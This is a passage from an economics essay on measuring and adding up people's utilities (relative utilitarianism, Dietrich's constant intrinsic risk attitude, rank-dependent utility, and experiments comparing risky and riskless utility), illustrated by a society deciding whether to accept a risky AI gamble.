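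The general proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, by which society maximizes a weighted sum of the Φs. When two people have equal and opposite strengths of preference, these cancel in the sum only if both people have the same weight. Independent Prospects, the condition that each person has a preference between some pair of lotteries to which everyone else is indifferent, guarantees that such a conflict exists between any two people.

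People's choices don't force us to measure strength of preference this way. Karni and Weymark ask why we shouldn't take the square root of the difference for one person and the cube for another. They give three reasons for their own measure. Probability differences are a natural measure of intensity, and they make expected utilities easy to calculate. They also ensure that equal and opposite preferences still cancel when the stakes shrink. If a coin flip decides whether society faces the choice at all, both people's strengths of preference halve. Karni and Weymark call all three arguments contentious. They add that no other measure seems able to yield relative utilitarianism from their axioms, but only someone who already wants that result has reason to choose the measure on those grounds.

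### A definition of strength, not a discovery

This measure rests on the assumptions that, within one life, equal differences in probability represent equal differences in strength of preference, and that moving from the worst outcome to the best matters equally for everyone. Karni and Weymark call their use of the measure a normative judgment and rely on that judgment to avoid the Sen–Weymark critique. They accept that the measure treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". In support, they cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought the assumption of equal capacity rested on ethics, not science.

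The log-welfare reading of the running example shows that one of the two assumptions can hold without the other. On that reading, catastrophe, the status quo and AI success have welfare levels of −6, 0 and 2.30 for both the enthusiast and the skeptic. They therefore have the same capacity for welfare, and the status quo is 72% of the way up the range for both. But on Karni and Weymark's measure, it is 40% of the way up for the enthusiast and 87% for the skeptic. The difference comes entirely from their attitudes to risk, so equalizing ranges hasn't removed risk attitude from the sum.

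Karni and Weymark think that if each person has an objective amount of well-being, it is implausible that Φ would match it for everyone. But they reply that including objective well-being would make social judgments depend on people's different capacities for it, which they deliberately leave out. This defends giving everyone the same range, but not using gambles to place the outcomes in between. Preferences over gambles reflect risk attitude as well as welfare, and their measure counts the result as welfare by definition.

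Hosoya proves that vNM utility coincides with strength of preference under certain axioms. Hosoya considers this result useful in practice because, if the axioms hold, economists could estimate strength of preference from choices between gambles.

### A prize that society can't win

The range of a person's utilities depends on which outcomes we include. Suppose society is considering the gamble on a tenfold rise in consumption, and someone points out that AI could conceivably bring a hundredfold rise, although nobody is offering a gamble on that.

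In the original units, the enthusiast's utilities now run from −6 to 99, a range of 105 instead of 15. The skeptic's run from −6 to 0.99, a range of 6.99 instead of 6.9. Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 gives the following utilities.

| | Catastrophe | Status quo | Tenfold success | Hundredfold success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast, before | 0 | 0.400 | 1 | |
| Skeptic, before | 0 | 0.870 | 1 | |
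| Enthusiast, after | 0 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 1 |
| Skeptic, after | 0 | 0.858 | 0.987 | 1 |

The status quo is now worth 0.9155 in total and tenfold success 1.1300. Society accepts the tenfold gamble if (1 − *r*) × 1.1300 exceeds 0.9155, so *r* must be below 19.0%. Before the hundredfold prize was introduced, the threshold was 36.5%.

The enthusiast gets less weight because the larger prize takes up most of their scale. The step from catastrophe to tenfold success used to cover the whole scale and now covers one seventh. The skeptic cares very little about the difference between a tenfold and a hundredfold rise, so the same step still covers 98.7% of the skeptic's scale. In the tenfold gamble, the skeptic now counts 6.9 times as much as the enthusiast. If the probability of catastrophe is 25%, society switches from accepting the gamble to refusing it, although neither person's preferences have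 changed.

Larger imaginary prizes lower the threshold for the tenfold gamble further. Including a thousandfold rise in consumption lowers it to 13.7%, and it approaches the skeptic's own tolerance of 13.0% as the imaginary prize grows without limit.

Karni and Weymark acknowledge this problem. They show that adding a new outcome can reverse society's ranking of two existing options, even if it becomes only one person's best outcome and leaves everyone else's best and worst unchanged. They compare this to a weakness of the Borda rule, a voting method that awards points by position on each ballot. Under that rule, adding a candidate can change which of the others wins.

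Terrible outcomes can have the same effect. Suppose we include a lasting tyranny that the enthusiast finds as bad as catastrophe, with a utility of −6, and the skeptic finds ten times as bad, at −60. This widens the skeptic's utility range, so the skeptic, who dreads the tyranny more, has less say over the tenfold gamble, and the gamble's threshold rises from 36.5% to 55.2%. Gonczarowski and Segev report that Arrow called the 0-to-1 rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because options that are worse for everyone can affect it. Their own scale ignores such options, but it still counts the hundredfold prize, which is better for everyone.

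### Which outcomes belong on the scale?

A defender of relative utilitarianism can reply that other outcomes have to matter somehow. If we scale the kindergarten children's utilities over only the two options, adding them up amounts to a majority vote, and a child dies so that four others can have an extra toy each. A person's preference between two sure options shows which one they prefer but not how much they prefer it, so we have to ask about other outcomes to find that out.

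The defender can add that a new outcome changes the weights only if it becomes someone's best or worst. A fivefold rise in consumption is between the status quo and tenfold success for both people. The enthusiast finds it as good as a 44% chance of tenfold success with the status quo otherwise, and the skeptic finds it as good as an 89% chance. Peitler and Schlag call such an outcome comparable, because each person finds it as good as some lottery over the outcomes already included. The lottery can differ from person to person, so a comparable outcome need not be redundant in Dhillon and Mertens's sense. Adding the fivefold rise leaves everyone's range unchanged, so the threshold stays the same.

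We still have to decide which extremes to include, and Peitler and Schlag defend two answers. They point out that Arrow also assumed, without saying so, that society's ranking doesn't depend on the menu, the set of alternatives currently available. We can relax either this assumption or the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In each case, they bar only comparable outcomes from affecting the ranking and derive a form of relative utilitarianism.

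**Scaling to the menu** uses only the alternatives society could choose now. If the menu contains only the status quo and the gamble itself, the result is again a majority vote. If we also count catastrophe and tenfold success, because the gamble can lead to them, the threshold stays at 36.5% until someone offers a gamble on the hundredfold prize. The threshold for the tenfold gamble then falls to 19.0%, even if society turns the new offer down. Peitler and Schlag recommend this method for bargaining, where a fair compromise depends on what the parties can achieve together.

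**Scaling to all possible alternatives** includes outcomes that society can't currently choose. Making a new option available then never changes how society ranks the existing ones. Peitler and Schlag recommend this for public policy, because governments often decide on one proposal at a time and a fixed scale keeps the decisions consistent.

They illustrate the second method with a company that can charge students and adults different prices. The best price customers could get is the cost of production, which is zero here, so everyone's utility scale has a natural top. If the law requires a single price, students' utility falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and adults' rises from 0.25 to 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, total utility is higher under separate prices. The usual measure, which adds up the benefits in dollars, is higher under a single price because adults gain more money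 than students lose.

The AI gamble has no such natural top. To apply the second method to the tenfold gamble, a government would first have to decide how rich AI could possibly make people. Peitler and Schlag suggest scaling to the menu when a problem has no natural bounds, so their two pieces of advice conflict for AI policy. They also warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each decision could justify almost any choice. Here, an adviser who wanted to stop the gamble could bring up ever larger prizes, and one who wanted to promote it could bring up outcomes that cautious people dread.

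### When people disagree about the odds

So far, the enthusiast and the skeptic have agreed on the probability of catastrophe. If people disagree about the odds, they may support the same option for incompatible reasons. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example in which two people consider a project that will result in either A or B. The first person is 90% sure of A, their best outcome, and regards B as their worst. The second is 90% sure of B and has the opposite preferences. Each therefore expects a utility of 0.9 from the project. A safe alternative would give the first person 0.9 and the second 0.8, so neither prefers it. But if they agreed that the chance of A was above 20% and below 90%, both would prefer the safe alternative.

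Philippe Mongin showed that if people differ in both beliefs and utilities, a society that respects all such agreements and maximizes expected utility must adopt one person's preferences. To avoid this result, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler applied the Pareto principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. Society's beliefs must then be a weighted average of people's beliefs, and its utility must be a weighted sum of their utilities.

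Brandl adds conditions on how society responds when people's preferences change, including a version of Dhillon and Mertens's condition on redundant options. The only rule that remains under these conditions averages everyone's beliefs with equal weight and adds their utilities on the 0-to-1 scale. In the example, the average belief gives each result a 50% chance. The project is then worth 1.0 in total and the safe alternative 1.7, so society chooses the safe alternative.

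Brandl's proof needs at least three people and four outcomes, and he leaves open whether the result holds for fewer. We can still apply the rule to the enthusiast and the skeptic. If the enthusiast thinks the probability of catastrophe is 10% and the skeptic thinks it is 50%, the average is 30%. This is below 36.5%, so society accepts the gamble.

The equal weights come from the requirement to treat people symmetrically. Without it, Brandl's other axioms give each person one fixed weight for beliefs and another for utilities. A society could then trust a good forecaster more without giving that person's interests more weight. If it gave the skeptic's forecast three times the weight of the enthusiast's, its estimate would be 40%, and it would refuse the gamble.

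## Can welfare and risk attitude be measured separately?

Every scale so far has used choices between gambles to place the outcomes, so people's attitudes to risk affect the sum. To remove that effect, we need to know how much of the curvature in a person's utility function comes from welfare. Choices between gambles can't show this on their own, so economists have added other inputs, such as questions that involve no risk or assumptions about people's attitudes to risk in welfare.

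### Comparing one change with another

The most direct approach is to ask people to compare changes, such as whether going from a consumption of 1 to 2 would be a bigger improvement than going from 2 to 4. Economists call a person's ranking of these changes a difference order. Moscati (2013), in *Austrian Debates on Utility Measurement from Menger to Hayek*, recounts that Austrian economists between the world wars mostly thought of utility as a ranking but accepted that people can also rank differences in utility. Alt (1936), in *Über die Meßbarkeit des Nutzens* ("On the Measurability of Utility"), gave conditions under which rankings of differences yield a numerical scale.

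The scale comes from counting equal steps. If a person thinks that going from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 are equally good changes, each doubling is one step, so AI success is 3.32 steps above 1 and the scale is logarithmic. If the equal steps are instead from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on, AI success is nine steps above 1 and the scale is linear. Like vNM utility, the scale is unique except for its zero and unit, but it is built without lotteries.

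*Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) compared this scale with the one from gambles. In its example, a person finds three oranges as good as a coin flip between eight oranges and none. Economists would usually call this person risk-averse, because the flip gives four oranges on average. But suppose the person thinks that going from no oranges to three is as big an improvement as going from three to eight. The value of three oranges is then halfway between the values of none and eight, which is the average value of the flip. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk-neutral.

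We could choose between the two readings of the enthusiast and the skeptic by asking them the same question, which level of consumption is halfway in value between the status quo and AI success. If both answer 3.16, the log-welfare reading is right about these gains, and the two differ in their attitudes to risk. If the enthusiast answers 5.5 and the skeptic 1.82, the amounts they find as good as a coin flip between the two outcomes, both are neutral to risk in welfare. Neither pair of answers would show whether success is a bigger gain for one person than for the other, since each person compares only changes in their own life.

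Bell and Raiffa (1988), in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion*, consider someone who finds $1,500 as good as a coin flip between $5,000 and nothing. The flip pays $2,500 on average, and they ask how much of the $1,000 difference comes from the declining value of each extra dollar and how much from being "nervous" about the gamble, which they call intrinsic risk aversion. If this person says that $2,000 is halfway in value between nothing and $5,000, we can attribute $500 to each.

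The difficulty is getting reliable answers. Dyer and Sarin review three methods:

- **Gambles.** This method assumes that people are neutral to risk in welfare, which is the point in dispute. According to Dyer and Sarin, Sarin showed that it works only if a person's ranking of preference differences in one possible state of the world doesn't depend on what they would get in the others. The vNM axioms do not imply this condition.
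- **Willingness to pay.** If someone would pay more to exchange B for A than D for C, we might conclude that the first improvement is larger. This works only if the value of the money doesn't depend on which of the outcomes the person has.
- **Introspection.** People can simply report which change is larger, but no choice they make can confirm the report.

Ordinary choices settle a few comparisons, as Dietrich notes. Going from catastrophe to AI success must be a bigger improvement than going from the status quo to AI success, because it also includes the improvement from catastrophe to the status quo. But choices between certain outcomes don't show whether the skeptic would lose more from catastrophe than they would gain from success. Introspection about catastrophe is also hard. To give it a welfare of −6 on the logarithmic scale, a person would have to judge that death would lower their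 welfare as much as a 403-fold rise in consumption would raise it.

### A constant attitude to risk in welfare

Dyer and Sarin report that Bell and Raiffa thought a rational person's intrinsic risk attitude should be the same at every level of value. This narrows the possible value functions for someone like the skeptic to a family that includes the logarithm and functions that level off as consumption rises.

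*Welfare vs. Utility* (Dietrich, *Economic Theory*, September 2026) adds conditions that leave only one function. The main condition is constant intrinsic risk attitude (CIRA). Under CIRA, a person who finds an even chance of a welfare of 1 or 2 as good as a certain 1.4 also finds an even chance of 2 or 3 as good as a certain 2.4. The same condition would be implausible for dollars. Someone who finds an even chance of $0 or $10,000 as good as a certain $2,000 would have to find an even chance of $100,000 or $110,000 as good as a certain $102,000, even though $10,000 matters much less to them at that level of wealth.

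Under CIRA, adding the same amount to every level of welfare must leave a person's choices unchanged, so it can change only the zero and unit of their vNM utility. A straight line has this property. So does an exponential, because *e*^(*ρ*(*W* + Δ)) is just *e*^(*ρW*) multiplied by the constant *e*^(*ρ*Δ). No other smooth increasing function does. Utility must therefore be

*U* = (*e*^(*ρW*) − 1)/*ρ*,

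and solving for welfare gives

*W* = log(*ρU* + 1)/*ρ*,

where log is the natural logarithm. The number *ρ* (rho) is the person's intrinsic risk attitude. It is positive for someone who likes risk in welfare and negative for someone who dislikes it. When *ρ* is 0, the formula becomes *W* = *U*, which is Bernoulli's view.

Economists can use *ρ* to divide ordinary risk aversion into two parts. In Dietrich's version,

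−*U*″/*U*′ = −*W*″/*W*′ − *ρW*′.

The left-hand side is the Arrow–Pratt measure. The first term on the right is the rate at which the value of extra consumption falls, and the second is the person's dislike of risk in welfare, multiplied by how much welfare an extra unit of consumption brings. Dyer and Sarin had derived the same equation for strength of preference. On the log-welfare reading, each term on the right is 1 for the skeptic in the status quo and 0.1 after AI success. The second term falls because a given amount of extra consumption adds a tenth as much to the skeptic's welfare, while their dislike of risk in welfare stays the same.

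### What fixes ρ

The formula contains a logarithm, so *ρU* + 1 must be positive for every outcome. The enthusiast's utility from consumption, *c* − 1, falls to −1 as consumption approaches zero and has no upper limit, so *ρ* must be between 0 and 1. AI success then adds between 2.30 and 9 to the enthusiast's welfare. The skeptic's utility has no lower limit and never reaches 1, so *ρ* must be between −1 and 0, and success adds between 0.9 and 2.30. CIRA alone therefore implies that the enthusiast is not averse to risk in welfare and that the skeptic does not seek it.

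To pick one value, Dietrich assumes a condition he calls Full-range, which says that situations can be arbitrarily good or bad, so that welfare can take any value. If the enthusiast's *ρ* were ½, their welfare would be 2 log((*c* + 1)/2), which stays above −1.39 however poor they are. Their welfare can fall without limit only if *ρ* = 1. In general, if utility has only a lower limit or only an upper limit, *ρ* is −1 divided by that limit. If it has neither, *ρ* is 0.

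A third condition, Normalisation, sets everyone's welfare to 0 and marginal welfare to 1 at a reference point. If we use the status quo as the reference point, we get the following results. (The moderate is the person with γ = 1.)

| | γ | Utility | Limits of utility | ρ | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 0 | *c* − 1 | −1 and none | 1 | log *c* |
| Moderate | 1 | log *c* | none | 0 | log *c* |
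| Skeptic | 2 | 1 − 1/*c* | none and 1 | −1 | log *c* |

When relative risk aversion is constant, *ρ* equals 1 − γ and welfare is the logarithm of consumption. AI success therefore adds 2.30 to the welfare of both the enthusiast and the skeptic, the only value possible for both under CIRA. Log welfare was only an assumption in the running example, but for consumption it follows from Dietrich's three conditions.

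Dietrich points out that economists who disagree about γ can now agree about welfare. But this also means a person's choices make very little difference to the result. Everyone with constant relative risk aversion gets the same welfare function, including someone who says every extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last. The result also depends on choices nobody has observed. We can estimate γ from gambles over ordinary amounts of money, whereas *ρ* depends on what happens to utility as consumption approaches zero or infinity. If the enthusiast's utility leveled off above a million times today's consumption, it would have both an upper and a lower limit, and no *ρ* would satisfy Full-range.

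Dietrich defends CIRA by treating a person's attitude to gaining or losing welfare as a stable trait of character, so that some people are cautious and others reckless whatever their situation. But a person close to misery might reasonably become more cautious. He defends Full-range by arguing that welfare has no upper limit if we can always find another improvement as large as the last. This argument fails if there is a best possible life.

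He also considers a version in which welfare is always positive and people have a constant attitude to risk in ratios of welfare. If we set welfare and marginal welfare to 1 in the status quo, welfare is *c* for both the enthusiast and the skeptic, and AI success adds 9 for each. The two versions fit the same choices. Dietrich prefers the original because he thinks it makes differences in welfare comparable, but he presents this as an informal conjecture.

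In both versions, the two people gain equally only because of Normalisation. Without it, AI success in the original version would still be as large an improvement for each person as going from a consumption of 10 to 100, but that improvement could be five times as large for the skeptic as for the enthusiast. Dietrich thinks Normalisation is most plausible at a point of misery, where everyone has the same basic needs, and grants that it is questionable elsewhere. The location of the reference point matters less here than it did for vNM utility. Moving it to half of today's consumption reduces the gain from AI success to 1.15 for both people.

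### Catastrophe is not a level of consumption

So far, every outcome has been a level of consumption. The skeptic gives catastrophe a utility of −6, the same as living on a seventh of today's consumption, so the formula gives it a welfare of −log 7, or −1.95. Someone with the same welfare levels who was risk-neutral in welfare would have a tolerance of 54.2%. The skeptic's tolerance is 13.0%, which shows a strong aversion to risk in welfare.

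The formula gives no value for the enthusiast, for whom death is worse than any degree of poverty. With *ρ* = 1 and *U* = −6, it requires a real logarithm of −5, which doesn't exist.

We could add catastrophe to the set of outcomes, but this would change *ρ*. If catastrophe were the worst outcome, welfare would have a minimum, which Full-range rules out. So we would also have to add outcomes worse than catastrophe, and others to fill the gap between it and extreme poverty. The table shows how the enthusiast's welfare depends on the lower limit of their utility.

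| Lower limit of utility | ρ | Welfare of catastrophe | Welfare gain from AI success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (consumption only) | 1 | No value | 2.30 |
| −7 | 1/7 | −13.6 | 5.79 |
| −12 | 1/12 | −8.32 | 6.72 |
| −60 | 1/60 | −6.32 | 8.39 |
| None | 0 | −6 | 9 |

The enthusiast's choices about the AI gamble are the same in every row. Once catastrophe is among the outcomes, the two no longer gain equally from AI success, which adds at least 5.50 to the enthusiast's welfare and 2.30 to the skeptic's. Outcomes worse than death don't affect the skeptic's *ρ*, which depends on the upper limit of utility. But if AI could also lengthen life, and this raised that limit from 1 to 6, the skeptic's welfare gain from a tenfold rise in consumption would fall from 2.30 to 0.98.

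Relative utilitarianism has a similar weakness, since an imaginary prize can change the weights it gives people. Dietrich's measure also depends on imaginary outcomes. To apply it to the AI gamble, we would have to decide how bad a fate worse than extinction could be.

### A second good as a yardstick

Alaoui and Penta reach almost the same formula with their imagined second good, which they call a yardstick. When no risk is involved, a person ranks combinations of *m* dollars and *y* units of the yardstick by *f*(*m*) + *y*, so *f*(*m*) is the value of the money in units of the yardstick. They also assume that the amount of the yardstick a person has doesn't affect that person's preferences among gambles over money.

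It follows that the person's vNM utility for money is

*u*(*m*) = *g*(*f*(*m*)),

where *g* has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that −*g*″/*g*′ is the same everywhere. The reason is that an extra unit of the yardstick adds 1 to *f*(*m*) + *y* for every amount of money, and this must not affect choices between gambles. As with CIRA, *g* can only be a straight line or an exponential. Alaoui and Penta write the exponential as (1 − *e*^(−*αx*))/*α*, so their *α* corresponds to −*ρ*. They note that Dietrich arrives at the same kind of parameter from different assumptions.

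We could use the yardstick to find out which reading of the enthusiast and the skeptic is right. We would set its unit so that, in the status quo, a small amount of consumption is worth the same amount of the yardstick. If the enthusiast finds a tenfold rise in consumption as good as 9 units of the yardstick, *α* is 0. If the rise is only as good as 2.30 units, *α* is −1 and the enthusiast likes risk for its own sake. Unlike Dietrich's method, this one can give two people with the same γ different functions for the value of money.

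A company that maximizes profit values every dollar equally, so *f* is a straight line, and any caution in the company's choices must come from *g*. Alaoui and Penta reply to Yaari that such a company can buy insurance without violating expected utility theory.

Finding a yardstick for people is much harder. A real good can stand in for the ideal one only if each extra unit is worth the same to a person, whatever else they have. Alaoui and Penta propose testing whether the amount of the good affects how people choose between gambles over money, and whether it affects how they trade the good for money. A good that fails either test is unsuitable, and one that passes both is suitable only if a suitable good exists at all, which we can't establish from people's choices. One artificial candidate is the share of a large crowd of anonymous strangers who receive a token.

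Even a suitable good reveals *α* only up to a choice of unit. To compare the enthusiast's *α* with the skeptic's, Alaoui and Penta have to assume that the good has the same exchange rate with the ideal yardstick for everyone. For catastrophe, the good would also have to be worth as much after everyone has died as before. Giving tokens to strangers fails this condition because the strangers would also have died.

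Alaoui and Penta also suggest doing without a yardstick by assuming that *f* itself has constant relative risk aversion, then estimating its curvature and *α* together from gambles. This fails for people whose overall relative risk aversion is constant, because the same two readings as before fit their choices equally well. The skeptic's choices fit either an *f* with a γ of 2 and *α* = 0 or a logarithmic *f* with *α* = 1. The enthusiast's choices fit either a linear *f* with *α* = 0 or a logarithmic *f* with *α* = −1.

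### Putting risk attitude in the probabilities

Yaari's theory puts risk attitude in the probabilities and leaves utility to measure only the value of outcomes, which he took to be a straight line in money. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, extends the method to curved utility functions. For a gamble with a probability *p* of the better of two outcomes, the value is

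*w*(*p*) × *u*(better) + (1 − *w*(*p*)) × *u*(worse),

where *w* is an increasing function with *w*(0) = 0 and *w*(1) = 1. A pessimist's *w*(*p*) is below *p*. With more than two outcomes, *w* applies to the probability of getting a given outcome or anything better, and an outcome's weight is the amount it adds to *w*. Economists call this rank-dependent utility because the weights depend on how the outcomes rank. (Earlier theories changed the probability of each outcome separately, which could lead people to prefer a gamble that was worse in every respect.) The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of this form, risk-weighted expected utility, as an account of how it can be rational to choose.

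Suppose that, for everyone, AI success has a welfare of 2.30 and catastrophe has a welfare of −6. A person then accepts the AI gamble if they give success a weight above 6/8.30, or 72.3%. Someone with *w*(*p*) = *p* has a tolerance of 27.7%. If *w*(*p*) = *p*², the chance of success must be at least 85.0%, so the tolerance is 15.0%. An exponent of 2.32 gives the skeptic's tolerance of 13.0%, and an exponent of 0.35 gives the enthusiast's 60%.

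In this case, other gambles can test the explanation. The skeptic is indifferent between a certain consumption of 1.82 and a coin flip between the status quo and AI success, but someone with logarithmic welfare and an exponent of 2.32 would be indifferent at 1.58. For the enthusiast, the corresponding figures are 5.5 and 6.06.

Rank-dependent theories also let us measure utility without knowing *w*. Suppose a person is indifferent between a coin flip for 30 or 1 and a coin flip for 20 or 2, and also between a flip for 30 or 2 and a flip for 20 or 4. In both cases, raising the worse prize exactly offsets cutting the better prize from 30 to 20. The ranking of the prizes never changes, so the weights are the same in all four flips. Going from 1 to 2 must therefore add as much utility as going from 2 to 4. This comparison uses only the person's choices, and their optimism or pessimism about probabilities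 doesn't affect it.

But this does not prove that the utility is free of risk attitude. A person could be pessimistic about probabilities and also dislike risk in welfare in Dietrich's sense, and the method would count the dislike as part of utility. Wakker rules this out because he thinks economics should have a single concept of utility for risk, welfare and everything else. He compares it to mass, which became central to physics only after physicists found that different ways of measuring it gave the same answer. He also objects that nobody can clearly observe a separate value function. Wakker concedes that his own theory is artificial in one respect, because an outcome's weight can change suddenly when its rank changes, and that the experimental support for the theory in 1994 was not very convincing.

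For people who satisfy the vNM axioms, such as the enthusiast and the skeptic, *w*(*p*) is *p*. A rank-dependent theorist therefore has no risk attitude to remove, so must attribute the whole shape of the utility function to the value of the outcomes. On that view, if a little extra consumption is worth the same to both people today, AI success is worth 9 to the enthusiast and 0.9 to the skeptic. From the same choices over consumption, Dietrich concludes that AI success is worth 2.30 to each.

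## Do people's choices under risk match their strength of preference?

Dietrich and the rank-dependent theorists draw different conclusions from the same choices. One way to test these conclusions is to measure people's preferences under risk and their strength of preference, using the same people for both. Since the 1950s, researchers have asked people to choose between gambles, which gives a utility function *u*, and to judge the size of improvements when no risk is involved, which gives a value function *v*. A curved relationship between *u* and *v* suggests an intrinsic risk attitude, unless one of the measurements is wrong.

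### Early comparisons usually found a gap

In 1952 Maurice Allais measured two functions for each of four people, one for strength of preference and one for choices under risk, and the two differed for all four people. In 1984 Imran Currim and Rakesh Sarin found a difference for 30 of 43 people who were choosing between jobs.

Fischer (1977), in *Convergent validation of decomposed multi-attribute utility assessment procedures*, also used jobs, each with three features. People's overall judgments of a job agreed closely with scores built up feature by feature, both with gambles and without. But for five of the ten participants, the *u* measured with gambles was not a straight-line function of the *v* measured without them. Barron, von Winterfeldt and Fischer (1984), in *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions*, used the same data to study how *u* and *v*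 can be related. If a person's value for a job is the sum of the values of its features, but its utility is a product, then *u* must be an exponential function of *v*, because exponentials turn sums into products.

Roman Krzysztofowicz tested the exponential form in 1983 with six water resources experts, who judged how much water a reservoir should promise its users when the supply was uncertain. For each expert, he measured a value function, a utility function after a pessimistic forecast, and another utility function after an optimistic one. Under each forecast, the results fitted a constant intrinsic risk attitude, as Dietrich's theory requires. But three of the six experts switched between liking and disliking risk when the forecast changed. They may have seen the same amount of water as a gain after the pessimistic forecast and as a loss after the optimistic one.

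The largest comparison involved about 250 Dutch farmers, whom Smidts interviewed in two consecutive years about the price of their potatoes. Smidts (1997), in *The relationship between risk attitude and strength of preference*, clearly rejected a linear relationship between *u* and *v* and found that an exponential one fitted better. Most of the farmers were intrinsically risk-seeking, yet Smidts (1990), in *Decision making under risk*, had described nearly all of them as neutral or averse to risk in prices. Both can be true of the same farmer if the added value of further price increases diminishes quickly enough. For such a farmer, *u* overstates the value of a large gain.

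### Distorted probabilities could produce the same gap

These comparisons generally assumed that people maximize expected utility. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, argue that this assumption may have created the gap. Different ways of measuring *u* from gambles should give the same answer, but earlier researchers had found that they disagreed with each other about as much as they disagreed with *v*. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, can explain this because it lets people give probabilities too much or too little weight. (For gambles with two outcomes that are both gains, it is the same as rank-dependent utility.)

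Abdellaoui and colleagues tested their explanation on 47 economics students in France. Each student compared a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, with 2,000 francs otherwise, to a one-third chance of a larger prize, with 1,000 francs otherwise. The researchers adjusted the larger prize until the student was indifferent, which happened at 8,048 francs on average. They then replaced the 5,000 francs with the student's answer and repeated the question, until they had six steps. As in Wakker's comparison of coin flips, each step adds the same amount of utility however the student distorts probabilities.

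For the riskless measure, they asked which amount would improve on the student's first answer as much as that answer improved on 5,000 francs, then repeated the question for higher amounts.

| Equal steps above 5,000 francs | From gambles | From riskless judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

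The first step is the same by design. The riskless amount is higher at every later step, but none of these differences is statistically significant, though a sample of 47 could miss a modest one. If the difference is real, *v* is slightly more curved than *u*, so the students were slightly risk-seeking in value, as were most of Smidts's farmers.

The students might have used the same rule of thumb for both sets of questions. To check this, Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 34 of them for the certain amount they found as good as a gamble between the top and bottom of their scale. The answers matched the table when the chance of the top prize was one third, but not when it was two thirds. In the second case, the certain amount should have been four steps up under expected utility, or about 18,000 francs, but it averaged only 13,329.

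Distorted probabilities can explain this, but a fixed intrinsic risk attitude can't, because it would bend *u* the same way at every probability. In other experiments, people on average treated a one-third chance as about one third but a two-thirds chance as only about 51%. With this correction, all four sets of answers agreed. A researcher who had used only the two-thirds gambles and assumed expected utility would have found a large gap between *u* and *v*, and might have mistaken it for a dislike of risk in welfare.

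The evidence has limits. The prizes reached about $4,500, so the choices were hypothetical. Abdellaoui and colleagues applied the same average distortion to everyone, and their analyses of individual students were too noisy to give significant results. Some students could therefore have liked risk in value and others disliked it without this showing in the averages.

*The Discrepancy between Risky and Riskless Utilities* (Stalmeier and Bezembinder 1999), an earlier study of health, compared gambles with judgments of differences in a sample of eight people. Here too, the two methods still disagreed clearly after a correction for distorted probabilities. Stalmeier and Bezembinder suspected that one method led people to think about gains and the other about losses. When they made the framing the same, seven people gave matching functions. A sample of seven is weak evidence that there is no difference,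 but the result suggests that the wording of the questions can cause a gap.

The dispute is partly about what explains a person's caution. Smidts attributes it to the relationship between *u* and *v*, while Abdellaoui and colleagues attribute it to the treatment of probabilities. Neither account supports using an uncorrected vNM utility as a measure of strength of preference. Even if the value function and the corrected utility function are the same, a vNM function fitted to someone's ordinary choices will still contain the distortion from how they treat probabilities.

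### Choices that involve no risk

Asking people how strongly they prefer something relies on introspection and gives them no financial reason to answer carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice* (Chung, Glimcher and Tymula, 2019) instead used real choices over two consumer goods. Participants chose between gambles on the goods and between bundles they would receive for certain, such as more of one good and less of the other. Across individuals, the study found no relationship between the curvature of utility in the gambles and the curvature of the trade-offs between bundles. In the gambles, people were cautious about gains and took risks to avoid losses, but their riskless trade-offs showed no such reversal between gains and losses.

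This evidence that risky and riskless utility differ may be weaker than it looks, because the trade-offs between bundles may give only a ranking. In that case, one utility function can fit both sets of choices, as Wakker shows in a 2022 reply that he summarizes in *Papers, Books, & Their Abstracts*. The experiment therefore challenges theories in which ordinary shopping decisions reveal the size of utility differences, but it doesn't show whether *u* matches strength of preference.

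Choices between earlier and later payments offer another riskless measure. Chung and colleagues report that Abdellaoui, Arthur Attema and Han Bleichrodt used such choices in 2010 and found that, for most people, the value of extra money falls as gains grow. But these choices also reflect how people perceive time, and a payment promised for next year may not feel certain. Either effect could contribute to a difference between *u* and a value function measured this way.

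### Measured risk attitudes change with the method

We would need a reliable measure of a person's risk attitude to remove it from their utility. Smidts measured farmers' risk attitude and strength of preference, each in two ways. The correlation between one year's answers and the next year's was between 0.19 and 0.45, so the first answer explained at most about a fifth of the variation in the second. Much of the difference between years was measurement error. When Smidts used a statistical model to estimate what the two methods had in common, the correlation between years rose to 0.82 for risk attitude and 0.61 for strength of preference. The farmers may have had fairly stable attitudes that any single set of questions measured badly. However, intrinsic risk attitude is found by comparing risk attitude with strength of preference, so it contains the errors of both, and its correlation over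 time was low.

*Eliciting risk attitudes* (Crosetto 2025), a set of lecture slides, reviews the standard laboratory tasks and finds low consistency both between and within tasks. Correcting for measurement error and for the biases of particular tasks helps only a little. The slides include 2015 estimates of γ for five tasks. Among men, γ was 0.57 when they worked through a list of ten pairs of lotteries. It was 0.30 when they collected boxes, one of which hid a bomb that would destroy their earnings, and −0.13 when they inflated a balloon that might burst.

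If we treated these as values of γ for consumption and kept the utility of catastrophe at −6, tolerance for the tenfold AI gamble would be 39.5%, 48.7% and 64.8%. This extrapolates very far from small laboratory prizes, but it shows that the choice of task alone could change someone's tolerance by 25 percentage points.

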